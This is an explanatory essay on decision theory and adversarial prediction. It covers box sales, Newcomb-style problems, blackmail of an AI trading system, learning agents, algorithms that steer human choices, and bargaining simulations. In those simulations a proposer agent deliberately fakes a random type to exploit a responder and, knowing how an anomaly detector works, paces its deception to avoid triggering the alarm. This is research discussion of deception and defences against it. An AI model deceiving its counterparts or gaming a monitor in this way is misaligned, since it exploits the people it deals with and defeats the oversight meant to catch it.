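A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

If the buyer takes a box, there is a 25 per cent chance that the seller failed to predict it and so put $3 inside. The box is therefore worth 75 cents on average, and by paying $1 for it he loses an average of 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist would keep his dollar, as would anyone who had seen that three out of four boxes bought by similar customers were empty.

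A causal decision theorist calculates differently, because his choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ be his probability that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, and p₂ the same for box 2. The chance of finding money is then 1 − p₁ in box 1 and 1 − p₂ in box 2. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, at least one of them is no more than one half. That box has at least an even chance of containing $3, so buying it seems to earn him at least 50 cents on average.

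These probabilities are second-order beliefs, since they concern what the seller expects the causal buyer to do. The buyer loses money because he doesn't revise them while deciding. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

The seller doesn't need to predict very well. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The causal buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, and she earns an average of 5.5 cents per sale. Many people are probably this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

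The sale resembles *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential players take only the closed box and usually get $1,000,000, while causal players take both and usually get $1,000. Causal theorists reply that the predictor gave causal players less to choose from. That reply doesn't justify the buyer's choice in the sale, because he could have kept his dollar by walking away.

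Advance notice can turn his average loss into a certain one. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday for a sale on Tuesday, and on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The causal buyer predicts his own behaviour as he would a stranger's and expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

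### Randomising and ratifiable choices

A causal theorist might try to make himself unpredictable. If he picks a box by tossing a coin and the seller cannot foresee the result, he finds money half the time and gains 50 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that standard causal theory never gives the buyer a positive reason to toss the coin, because a random choice between two boxes cannot be worth more than the box he already thinks is better. Levinstein and Soares show how badly this can turn out, using a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will kill him if they are in the same city. The man values his life at $1,000 and can pay $1 for a coin whose result Death cannot predict. Without the coin he is certain to die, and with it he has an even chance of surviving. But on the causal calculation at least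 one of the cities is worth $500 or more to him, while the coin is worth $499, so he doesn't buy it.

The seller can also discourage coin tosses by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer take out a coin. A causal buyer will then avoid tossing one, which makes him predictable again. If the buyer is a program with no source of randomness, a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly.

Some causal theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best by the causal calculation once the agent knows he will make it. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. If he knows he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he knows he will buy nothing, both boxes probably contain $3, so buying one looks better. Deciding by an unpredictable coin toss is ratifiable unless the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss a coin.

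In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends a version of causal theory in which an option must be best at the moment of choice. Since no option is, the buyer should remain undecided and let his indecision resolve itself. If the seller cannot foresee how it will resolve, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an evidential buyer. If she can, the buyer has no stable choice. Schwarz sees no appeal in saying that buying a box is then the right choice, but he could understand someone who held that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option. Paying 20 cents on Monday would then be reasonable for someone who knows he is likely to do something stupid on Tuesday.

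Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and judges each option by its worst result across them. Either box then looks like a bad purchase, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal theorists want.

### A letter about termites

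The blackmail case is called *XOR blackmail*, after the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor known for her honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether he would pay her $1,000 if she sent him a letter asking for it. She sends the letter if the house has termites and he would not pay, or if it has no termites and he would. Otherwise she does not send it. The letter explains all this.

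Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor never makes mistakes. If the homeowner pays, he has no termites and loses $1,000. If he refuses, he has termites and loses $1,000,000. An evidential theorist therefore pays, while a causal theorist refuses because paying cannot remove any termites.

The effect of paying is easier to see across many houses. Suppose there are 1,000 homeowners and a 1 per cent risk of termites.

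| Everyone's policy | Houses with termites | Who gets a letter | Total payments | Average loss per homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | The 990 without termites | $990,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 10 | The 10 with termites | $0 | $10,000 |

Ten houses have termites under either policy. A policy of paying changes only who gets a letter, and it costs each homeowner an extra $990 on average. (Levinstein and Soares's formula puts the extra cost at $1,000, because it charges payers even when no letter comes.)

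The blackmailer does not need to predict very well either. Suppose she knows for certain whether there are termites but correctly predicts whether a homeowner will pay only 52 per cent of the time. An evidential homeowner who gets the letter expects to lose about $10,200 if he pays and $10,800 if he refuses, so he still pays.

In the twin dilemma, an evidential agent that knew its own inclinations could no longer treat its choice as evidence about its twin. Self-knowledge does not help the homeowner in the same way, because the rule for sending the letter still links his payment to the termites. Soares and Fallenstein designed an earlier version of the case to show this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), in which an AI system that trades shares believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its code demands $100 million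 on the same terms as the letter. A system that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $600,000 for one that refuses.

### Choosing by policy

The buyer and the homeowner can both avoid these losses by asking which policy does best, given that the adversary will predict it. For the buyer, a policy of buying either box loses 25 cents on average, while declining loses nothing. For the homeowner, a policy of refusing to pay saves $990.

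*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains that to choose this way, an agent has to compare whole decision rules instead of single acts, and must not update on its observations when it compares them. Theories with both features are called *updateless*. Comparing rules is not enough by itself, because an evidential homeowner who compares "pay" and "refuse" as rules but takes the letter's arrival as given will still pay.

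In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, puts $1 million in one box only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 in the other when he sees the million. Once he sees it, causal and evidential decision theory both tell him to take both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this, so players who follow either theory average $11,000. A player whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when he sees the million averages $990,010.

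Functional decision theory is also updateless, and it treats both an accurate predictor and a twin as things that would change along with the agent's own output. But being updateless is not enough to make twins cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues find that an updateless causal agent still defects, because its policy doesn't physically cause the twin's policy.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a threat that works against both causal and evidential agents. The researcher writes a computer virus that will crash the market and cost her and the trading system at least $150 million each, unless the system pays her $100 million within a day. She releases the virus only if she is quite sure the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal or evidential system pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the damage is exactly $150 million,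 refusing is the better policy as long as there is less than a two-thirds chance that she mistakenly releases the virus against a system that would refuse.

| Way of deciding | Box sale | Termite letter | Market virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Buys | Refuses | Pays |
| Evidential | Declines | Pays | Pays |
| Functional or updateless evidential | Declines | Refuses | Refuses |

An agent can also use causal theory to choose a policy, but the result depends on when the agent imagines making the choice. If the buyer in the two-day sale imagines choosing on Monday, he will refuse to pay the 20 cents, because paying is worse than declining both offers. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so he will still buy a box on Tuesday. He could imagine choosing earlier, but he has to decide how much earlier. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if he goes back to his first decision, his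 choice in Newcomb's problem could depend on whether, two days before, he had to decide about eating a peppermint.

### What the agent has to know

To choose the best policy in the box sale, the buyer needs to know how accurately the seller predicts his choice. He should decline if she is right more than two thirds of the time. If she is right only 60 per cent of the time, a policy of buying earns him 20 cents on average.

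He also needs to know what she bases her predictions on. Suppose she has noticed that blue-eyed customers usually buy box 1, and she predicts from eye colour alone. A blue-eyed buyer's reasoning then has no effect on her prediction, so he should buy box 2. Levinstein and Soares make the same point about a predictor in Newcomb's problem who judges players by their eyes. The buyer can't tell from her success rate alone whether she is modelling his reasoning or relying on a statistic about people like him.

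The homeowner needs less information. He should refuse no matter how accurate the blackmailer is, as long as he knows that his policy doesn't affect whether he has termites.

A more general problem for functional theory is that an agent using it has to know what would happen if its own algorithm gave a different output, even though a fixed algorithm with fixed inputs logically can't. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how the agent could find this out. A causal agent can learn what its acts do from experiments, and an evidential agent can learn from watching similar agents. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that functional theory also needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to count. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute, because agents using it can learn from observation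 alone.

An agent that is still reasoning also has to decide when to choose its policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, abramdemski (2017) proposes that the agent reason briefly, choose a policy using its beliefs at that point, and let the policy depend on whatever it works out later. This agent refuses to pay in the termite case. But its beliefs are too crude to be useful if it chooses too early, and an agent that waits too long already knows things it should have ignored. abramdemski offers no principled way to pick the moment and calls the method "a dirty trick".

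Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, look for a way to reach the best policy within causal theory. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure it isn't the simulation. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem thinks he has an even chance of being the simulation. If he is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If he isn't, it costs him $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by $499,500, even for a causal theorist.

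Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach extends to many other problems, including those where nobody runs a simulation. With the right beliefs about which copy it might be, a causal agent can accept the policy that was best in advance, although it may find other policies acceptable too. The proof requires the predictor's behaviour to change smoothly as the agent's probabilities change. If the predictor's behaviour jumps, there are cases where no reasonable beliefs of this kind will work.

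### Replies for evidential theory

Evidential theorists can point out that an evidential homeowner would commit to refusing if he could do so before the letter arrives, because at that point his policy is no evidence about whether he has termites. A homeowner who follows the updateless version of the theory refuses even without committing in advance. But neither option helps an ordinary evidential theorist who first considers the problem after opening the letter.

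He may be able to use the idea that he is in a simulation. Suppose the blackmailer always makes her prediction by simulating him as he reads the letter. Reading it then doesn't prove that she has really sent it. Whether this changes his decision depends on an old dispute about how to count copies:

- Under "halfing", he gives a possible world the same weight however many copies of him it contains. The chance of termites stays at 1 per cent whatever he does, so he refuses.
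- Under "thirding", a world that contains both him and a simulation of him gets twice the weight of a world that contains only the simulation. The chance of termites is then about 0.5 per cent if he pays and 2 per cent if he refuses. That difference is worth far more than $1,000, so he pays.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) offers a case without a blackmailer, because evidential theorists could also argue that such a blackmailer is too exotic to matter. A man's captors have tossed a coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. It is red 90 per cent of the time if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent of the time if it landed heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. He forgets each decision afterwards, but he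 knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

He now sees a red light. If he does not pay, he should think there is a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he pays, the two lights are either both red, which leaves the chance at 90 per cent, or green and then red, which makes it 50 per cent. He doesn't know which, so his estimate is somewhere between the two. Under evidential theory he should pay, even though he gets only a less informative light for his dollar.

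Isaacs and Levinstein say this verdict would plausibly change if people were required to make only ratifiable choices. They are sceptical of the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option, as it does in the box sale. Their argument depends on a disputed view of how people should estimate probabilities when they may have lost their memory.

### An adversary for every theory

Falling into a trap may not count against a decision theory if an adversary can design one for any theory. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to build a trap for any theory X, including functional theory. An agent can take either a clear box containing $1,000 or a closed box, but not both. The closed box is empty if X permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. If X requires taking the clear box, its followers get $1,000 but would have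 got $2,000 from the closed box. If X requires taking the closed box, they get nothing and would have done better with the clear one.

This problem is hard to dismiss as unfair, because what an agent gets depends only on which box it takes, and nobody has to predict the agent or know which theory it follows. One reply is that followers of different theories do not face the same problem, because they can each work out their own choice and so have different beliefs about the closed box. But as Skalse notes, the same could be true of causal and evidential players in Newcomb's problem. If so, comparing their winnings would not show which theory is better.

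Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that every decision theory does worse than some other theory in some problem. Their narrower objection is that a causal buyer loses money when he could have walked away without losing any. His loss also gives the seller a reason to set up the sale, whereas someone who set up Skalse's boxes would only be giving money away.

As with the twins, causal theorists can deny that winning more shows an agent to be rational. Schwarz does so for Newcomb's problem, and a causal theorist can say the same about the market virus. On this view, it may be useful to be the sort of agent that refuses to pay, but once the virus is out, paying is still the rational thing to do.

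### What learning programs settle on

Most AI systems learn how to act from rewards, without using an explicit decision theory. Those rewards can depend on a system's policy as well as its acts. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and nobody else on the road knows which, careful driving may look better. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they may start cutting them off.

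The proof that many learners can settle only on causal-style policies applies to *value-based* learners, which estimate how much each action will earn and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner's estimates become accurate, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner still takes is the best one available given how other agents respond to that policy.

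This can lead to a bad policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the closed box with a probability equal to the learner's rate of taking one box. Taking one box earns 10 points if the closed box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both earns 15 or 5. A learner that always takes one box averages 10, and a learner that always takes both averages 5. But whatever the learner's current policy, taking both boxes earns 5 points more on average than taking one, so the only policy it can settle on is always taking both.

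The same test gives a better result in the termite case if the blackmailer predicts how often the learner pays. Once a letter has arrived, paying always costs an extra $1,000, so refusing is the only ratifiable policy. However, the proof does not guarantee that a learner will learn to refuse. A learner that refuses will receive letters only when it has termites, and the losses from the termites could make paying seem better for a while.

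In some problems, learners never settle on a policy. When Death predicts a traveller's policy and the two cities are equally attractive, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. An *ε-greedy* learner can't settle on this mixture because it always takes the action it currently rates highest, except in occasional random trials. A *softmax* learner also chooses lower-rated actions, but less often. In similar problems, it can settle on such mixtures if it shifts towards the highest-rated action slowly enough. However, Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and softmax learners move away from it whenever they get close.

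The box sale has no ratifiable policy that always makes the same choice, so an ε-greedy learner could not settle on one choice there either. If it rarely experiments, it should still end up declining most of the time. While it declines, the seller expects no purchase and usually fills both boxes, so an occasional trial makes buying look profitable. The learner then starts buying, finds mostly empty boxes, and goes back to declining.

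Learners that estimate the value of whole policies avoid these problems. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners usually settle on the best policy among those they consider. Here, they would decline the boxes and refuse to pay for the letter, provided they had tried each policy long enough for the adversary to respond.

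## A proposer who reasons more deeply than the responder

The seller of boxes and the blackmailer knew which decision theory their victim followed. Most people follow no explicit theory, but an adversary can still learn from data how they choose. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built adversaries that do this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* and tested them on people recruited online.

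### Steering people with a model of how they learn

The researchers first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, using the method from *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019). They trained an adversary by trial and error against this network, because training it against people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants.

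| Task | What the adversary chose | Limits on it | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two squares, 100 times | Which squares would pay in each round | Exactly 25 rewards for each square | 157 people picked the target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key at one signal but not at another, 350 times | The order of the signals | 90% had to be "press" signals | 139 people averaged 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
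| Invest money with a partner, 10 rounds | How much to repay | Repayments of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | With 209 people, it earned more than a partner who repaid at random |

In the first task, the adversary had to give both squares the same number of rewards, but it could choose when. It rewarded the target square early on, and once a person had settled on that square, it assigned rewards to the other one, where she was unlikely to find them. Some simulated players went back to the target after trying the other square without success. For these players, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each visit to it.

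The second task produced few extra errors, but the adversary could only reorder the signals and did not see people's responses. In the third task, it began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing more, and repaid nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to make the two players' earnings more equal, narrowed the gap.

An adversary of this kind needs the right model of its victim. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, got that algorithm to pick the target 73.4 per cent of the time. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learning to pick the target only 55.2 per cent of the time.

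The model doesn't have to be a neural network. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) hand-wrote an algorithm for the same task, on the hunch that people like regularity. The algorithm rewarded the target square in an easily followed pattern and broke off the pattern whenever a person strayed. People picked the target 69.8 per cent of the time. Those who divided their choices about evenly collected 28 rewards on average, and the rest collected 24.6. But *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) found that designing rewards with a quantitative model was the most successful approach in its task, so it is unclear how much a fitted model adds.

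These adversaries predict people's behavior from their records, which is level-0 reasoning, and plan far ahead. They aren't designed to represent what a person believes about them, although the network for the investment task may have learned some effects of such beliefs.

### Acting out a false type

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary that models its victim's beliefs. The adversary is the proposer in 12 rounds of the ultimatum game, and the victim is the responder. In each round, the proposer offers her a share of 1 unit of money, in steps of 0.1, and both get nothing if she rejects the offer.

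Each agent has a type, which consists of what it wants and what it believes. An agent at level k assumes that the other is at level k − 1 and assigns a probability to each type she might be, including the beliefs she might hold about it. After every move it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type would make that move.

The levels match the ones used so far. Below level 0 are three kinds of proposer that make no predictions. Two are reactive. They start with offers close to zero, then offer more after a rejection and less after an acceptance. One always keeps at least 0.1 for itself and the other at least 0.5. The third kind makes random offers and ignores the responses.

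A level-0 responder tries to work out which of the three types of proposer she faces. If the proposer is reactive, she rejects low offers until they stop improving. If the proposer is random, rejecting an offer doesn't improve the next one, so she accepts any offer.

A level-1 proposer can simulate all of this, and it predicts that it will do best if the responder believes it is a random proposer. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a reactive proposer would hardly ever make. The responder concludes that the offers are random and begins to accept them. The proposer then cuts its offers to the minimum and keeps them there.

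One offer can be enough to mislead the responder. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) studies the same game with reactive proposers that seldom make errors. With the paper's settings, a reactive proposer opens with an offer of 0.1 about once in 22,000 games, and a random proposer does so once in 11. If the responder initially considers the three types equally likely, an opening offer of 0.1 makes her 99.9 per cent sure that the proposer is random. Lower offers afterwards don't count against this belief, because a random proposer is as likely to make a low offer as a high one.

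Suppose the proposer opens with 0.4 and then offers 0.1 eleven times. If the responder accepts every offer, she gets 1.5 units and the proposer keeps 10.5. She would have expected 6 from a truly random proposer. In the *ℵ-IPOMDP* simulations, the level-1 proposer kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the responder expected, depending on how large a share it insisted on.

### Why the responder cannot work it out

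The responder applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only moves probability between the three types of proposer she already considers, and none of them predicts the actual proposer's behavior. She can only ask which of the three best explains the offers, however odd they become.

She could add a fourth type, a proposer that simulates her. But she would then have to predict an agent whose calculations cover everything she might think, including her thoughts about this new type. Alon and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed depth of reasoning cannot do this without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. She can model a proposer that simulates a level-0 responder, but this makes her a level-2 responder, whom a level-3 proposer can deceive. (FairBots get around a similar regress by proving something about the whole loop of predictions, but they can read each other's code.)

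One more level of reasoning helps the responder against this proposer. In the 2024 simulations, a level-2 responder recognised that the random offers were fake. She then rejected low offers, pretending that she would never accept less than 0.35. The more demanding proposer raised its offers in response, but never above 0.4. It could not represent a responder who had recognised its deception, so it mistook her for a level-0 responder with high standards.

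### Noticing that something is wrong

A responder who cannot reason more deeply may still notice that her predictions are failing. Alon and colleagues build a defence on this, which they call the ℵ-mechanism, after the Hebrew letter aleph. After each offer, the responder does the following:

1. For each type she knows, she simulates 200 versions of the game so far.
2. She compresses the actual sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and checks whether it shrinks about as much as the simulated ones. A long run of identical offers shrinks far more than random offers do.
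3. She checks whether her total earnings are within the range that the simulations produced.
4. She permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
5. If no type is left, she concludes that the proposer is outside her model, and she rejects every offer from then on.

Two settings, δ for the compression check and ω for the earnings check, determine how strict she is. At 0.1, a check accepts the middle 80 per cent of simulated results, and at 0.3 only the middle 40 per cent.

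Rejecting everything leaves both players with nothing, so the defence works mainly as a threat. The threat is credible because the proposer reasons deeply enough to simulate the responder, including the alarm, and so already knows that she will carry it out. She doesn't have to convince the proposer of this, as a victim of extortion would have to convince the extortioner. A proposer that didn't know about the alarm would set it off.

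The earnings check forces a deceiver to give away more. Over 12 rounds, a random proposer offers 6 units in total on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. To pass the check through the last round, a deceiver must therefore hand over about 4.6 units when ω is 0.1, three times as much as in the example above, and about 5.4 when ω is 0.3.

In the simulations, the proposers still pretended to be random, but they varied their offers more and could no longer keep them all low. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the proposer's total earnings to the responder's fell by more than 40 per cent. A smaller ratio does not always mean the responder earns more, so the next table shows roughly what she earned per round.

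| Proposer | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, insists on keeping 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 at the best settings |
| Level 1, insists on keeping 0.5 | 0.1 | Less than 0.1, unless δ and ω are both 0.1 |
| Truly random | 0.5 | 0.4 at lenient settings, much less at strict ones |

The responder usually made both players poorer when she faced the more demanding deceiver. This proposer gained too little from the offers that would have passed her checks, so it soon set off the alarm. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence because deceiving her is no longer profitable. But she benefits from deterrence only if the proposer then treats her better or a more honest one replaces it. In a single game with one partner, she loses her 0.1 a round and gets nothing in return.

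### Bluffing in a zero-sum game

The defence has a smaller downside in a game where the players can't gain by cooperating. Alon and colleagues also simulate a zero-sum game with two possible sets of payoffs. One set, chosen at random, applies for all 12 rounds. The row player may know which set it is, but the column player never does, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. The table shows what the row player wins from the column player, with the first set before the slash and the second after it.

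| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 2 / −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | −2 / 2 |

Suppose the first set applies and the row player knows it. If the row player doesn't predict the column player's choice and treats every column as equally likely, it plays top, which averages 2 points, while bottom averages two thirds of a point. A level-0 column player sees that move, infers that the first set applies, and plays middle, where she loses nothing.

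A level-1 row player exploits this inference by opening with bottom. The column player then believes that the second set applies and plays left, which would be safe if she were right. Because she is wrong, she loses 4 points each round and scores 8 fewer than the row player. In the simulations, this gap averaged 7 points.

A level-2 column player expects the bluff. She plays right while the row player plays bottom, and wins 2 points a round. The row player models her as level 0, so it attributes her choices to random error and keeps losing.

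With the ℵ-mechanism, the row player notices that no level-0 column player would behave like this. It has only her moves to go on, because the payoffs are hidden. The row player then switches to top, the row with the better worst case, and her best reply is middle. Both score 0 from then on. Like random play in rock-paper-scissors, this policy protects the row player without requiring it to understand its opponent. If the row player were wrong about her, it would lose only the chance to exploit her.

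### False alarms and informed adversaries

In the bargaining game, a false alarm does the responder much more harm. If she wrongly decides after six rounds that a random proposer is a deceiver, she turns down offers worth 3 units on average over the rest of the game.

False alarms are common. Even with both settings at a lenient 0.1, each check rejects up to a fifth of the sequences that a truly random proposer would produce. The responder repeats the checks every round and never reinstates a type she has ruled out, so the errors build up. The chance of a false alarm stayed below one half at these settings, but at strict settings one was almost certain.

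In the table of earnings, the defence gains the responder at best about 0.1 a round against the less demanding deceiver and loses her about 0.1 against a random proposer. By this rough estimate, it is worthwhile only if she meets deceivers at least as often as random proposers. The estimate is optimistic because it uses the best result against each opponent, and no single setting was best against all of them.

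She also can't tell from the alarm what kind of proposer she has met. It can go off because the proposer is simpler than she assumed, because she started with a wrong idea of what proposers want, or because her earnings are too high. An unexpectedly generous proposer could lead her to refuse good offers. Alon and colleagues suggest that she could ignore the alarm when she earns more than she expected, but point out that a patient deceiver might be generous until the end.

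The proposers in these simulations know exactly how the detector works. The less demanding one uses this knowledge to keep up its pretence for as long as that is profitable, and then triggers the alarm. With both settings at 0.3, it triggered the alarm after six rounds. A proposer that imitated random offers perfectly would never be caught, but it would have to give away as much money as a random proposer does. The detector is weak in the last round because an alarm after the final offer doesn't reduce the proposer's earnings.

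*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that an agent who reasons more deeply than the responder can manipulate the defence too. The defence only limits what such an agent can do without setting off the alarm. The responder could instead react to an alarm by reasoning more deeply, but this might start an arms race that takes a lot of computation. A milder remedy would be to replace the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, so that the responder does not punish an innocent mistake for the rest of the game.

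### The cost of excessive suspicion

Deeper reasoning can also produce false suspicion without any alarm. In their study of paranoia, Alon and colleagues paired the level-2 responder with the simple proposers from below level 0. She knows that a level-1 proposer would pretend to be random, so she is slow to believe that any proposer really is. She took an average of five rounds to recognise a truly random proposer, while a level-0 responder needed two.

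The level-2 responder did worse against reactive proposers. She assumes that any proposer who isn't random is at level 1, and a level-1 proposer would not open with an offer of nothing. When a reactive proposer does so, the closest match she can find is a random one. She therefore accepts most of its low offers, which stay low because the proposer raises them only after a rejection. A level-0 responder with no minimum of her own would have kept rejecting until the offers reached 0.5. The level-2 responder could have done the same, but she never rejects enough offers to learn that rejecting them raises later ones.

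Alon and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism for paranoia, in which a person reads elaborate intentions into simple behaviour. The match is loose, because their responder loses money by being too docile rather than by being hostile. Her suspicion also depends on the proposers being predictable. When the researchers made all the agents' choices much noisier, she interpreted random offers as honest errors by a level-1 proposer instead of as a trick.

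Suspicion can also lead an agent to discount honest signals. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), a seller watches a buyer choose between an apple and an orange, then sets prices for the buyer's next purchase. A level-1 buyer chooses with those prices in mind, so its choice reveals less about what it likes. A level-2 seller expects this and gives the choice less weight or ignores it. If the buyer was choosing naively, the seller discards useful information about what the buyer likes.

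These problems arise because each agent is certain that the other reasons exactly one level below it. An agent that gives some weight to several possible levels, as de Weerd and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors players do, could learn that its opponent is simple, but this would take more computation. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats deciding whether to model another mind, and how deeply, as a separate step before the modelling.

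The evidence from people is suggestive but does not test either model directly. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* reports that people with higher paranoia scores were more likely to think that a player dividing up money meant them harm, even when that player had no rational reason to harm them. The difference between people with high and low scores did not detectably change with how much a harmful choice would cost that player. The researchers interpret this as a lower default threshold for detecting social threats in paranoid people, which resembles an oversensitive alarm. *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* reports mixed results from ultimatum games. In one study, patients with schizophrenia rejected more fair offers than healthy people did and also accepted more unfair ones. An oversensitive alarm could explain the rejections and an over-deep model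 the acceptances, but other studies found no difference in how often patients and healthy people accepted offers.

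## Chicken against an opponent who can predict you

The responder in the bargaining games lost money because she reasoned less deeply than the proposer. In Chicken, an agent can lose because it predicts too well. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or go straight. The agent's payoff stands first:

| | She swerves | She goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
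| **Agent goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here the agent's best choice depends on the other driver's. If she swerves with probability s, going straight earns s − 10(1 − s) on average and swerving earns −(1 − s), so going straight is better only if s is above 90 per cent. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always swerves and the other never does. In the third, each goes straight 10 per cent of the time, they crash in one game in a hundred, and each averages −0.1.

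Now suppose she throws her steering wheel out of the window, and the agent sees it. The agent swerves and gets −1 instead of −10, so predicting her saves it 9 points. But she threw the wheel away only because she knew the agent would see it and swerve. An agent that predicts accurately and replies optimally gives way to anyone who has committed to going straight, whether it predicts them from their record, their code or their beliefs.

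A commitment can't influence an agent that doesn't see it. Suppose the agent goes straight unless it sees its opponent commit to going straight, and she thinks it will notice her commitment with probability v. Committing earns her v − 10(1 − v) and swerving earns her −1, so she should commit only if v is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If she thinks the agent misses one commitment in five, she should therefore swerve, and the agent can safely go straight. If she wrongly thinks it sees every commitment, she will commit, and they will crash if it misses hers.

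### Commitment and strategic ignorance

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the classic account of these tactics. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can now take $16,000 or lose the sale. She has what Schelling, borrowing a legal term, calls the "last clear chance" to prevent a loss to both.

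The tactic works only if the seller learns of the bet and cannot persuade the third party to cancel it. It can also fail if both sides use it. For example, when people bargain by post and signed offers are binding, two incompatible offers may cross in the post.

A player who is known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because no threat can deter him from making his own commitment. Schelling recommends that soldiers facing a riot be strangers to the area and show no reaction to jeers, so that the rioters can see their threats are not getting through. Children use the same defence when they avoid a parent's warning glance. But the defence works only if the person making the threat can see, before she commits herself, that it won't be received. Being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if she is already bound to carry out the threat.

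Schelling notes that known ignorance has no such value in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent would simply exploit it.

### Replying to acts and to policies

An agent can respond to its opponent's action or to how the opponent decides. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, a forum post, arranges these responses in a hierarchy.

| What the agent replies to | What it does in Chicken |
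|---|---|
| Her act | Swerves if she goes straight, and goes straight if she swerves |
| Her policy | Goes straight if she would see this and swerve |
| Her policy for replying to policies | Never swerves, if she goes straight only against agents that would swerve |

Each kind of agent beats the kind in the row above. These steps differ from the reasoning levels used so far, because a level-2 player of rock-paper-scissors goes through several rounds of anticipation but still forecasts a move and replies to it, like the agent in the first row. The agent in the last row reasons its way to acting like one that cannot predict its opponent at all.

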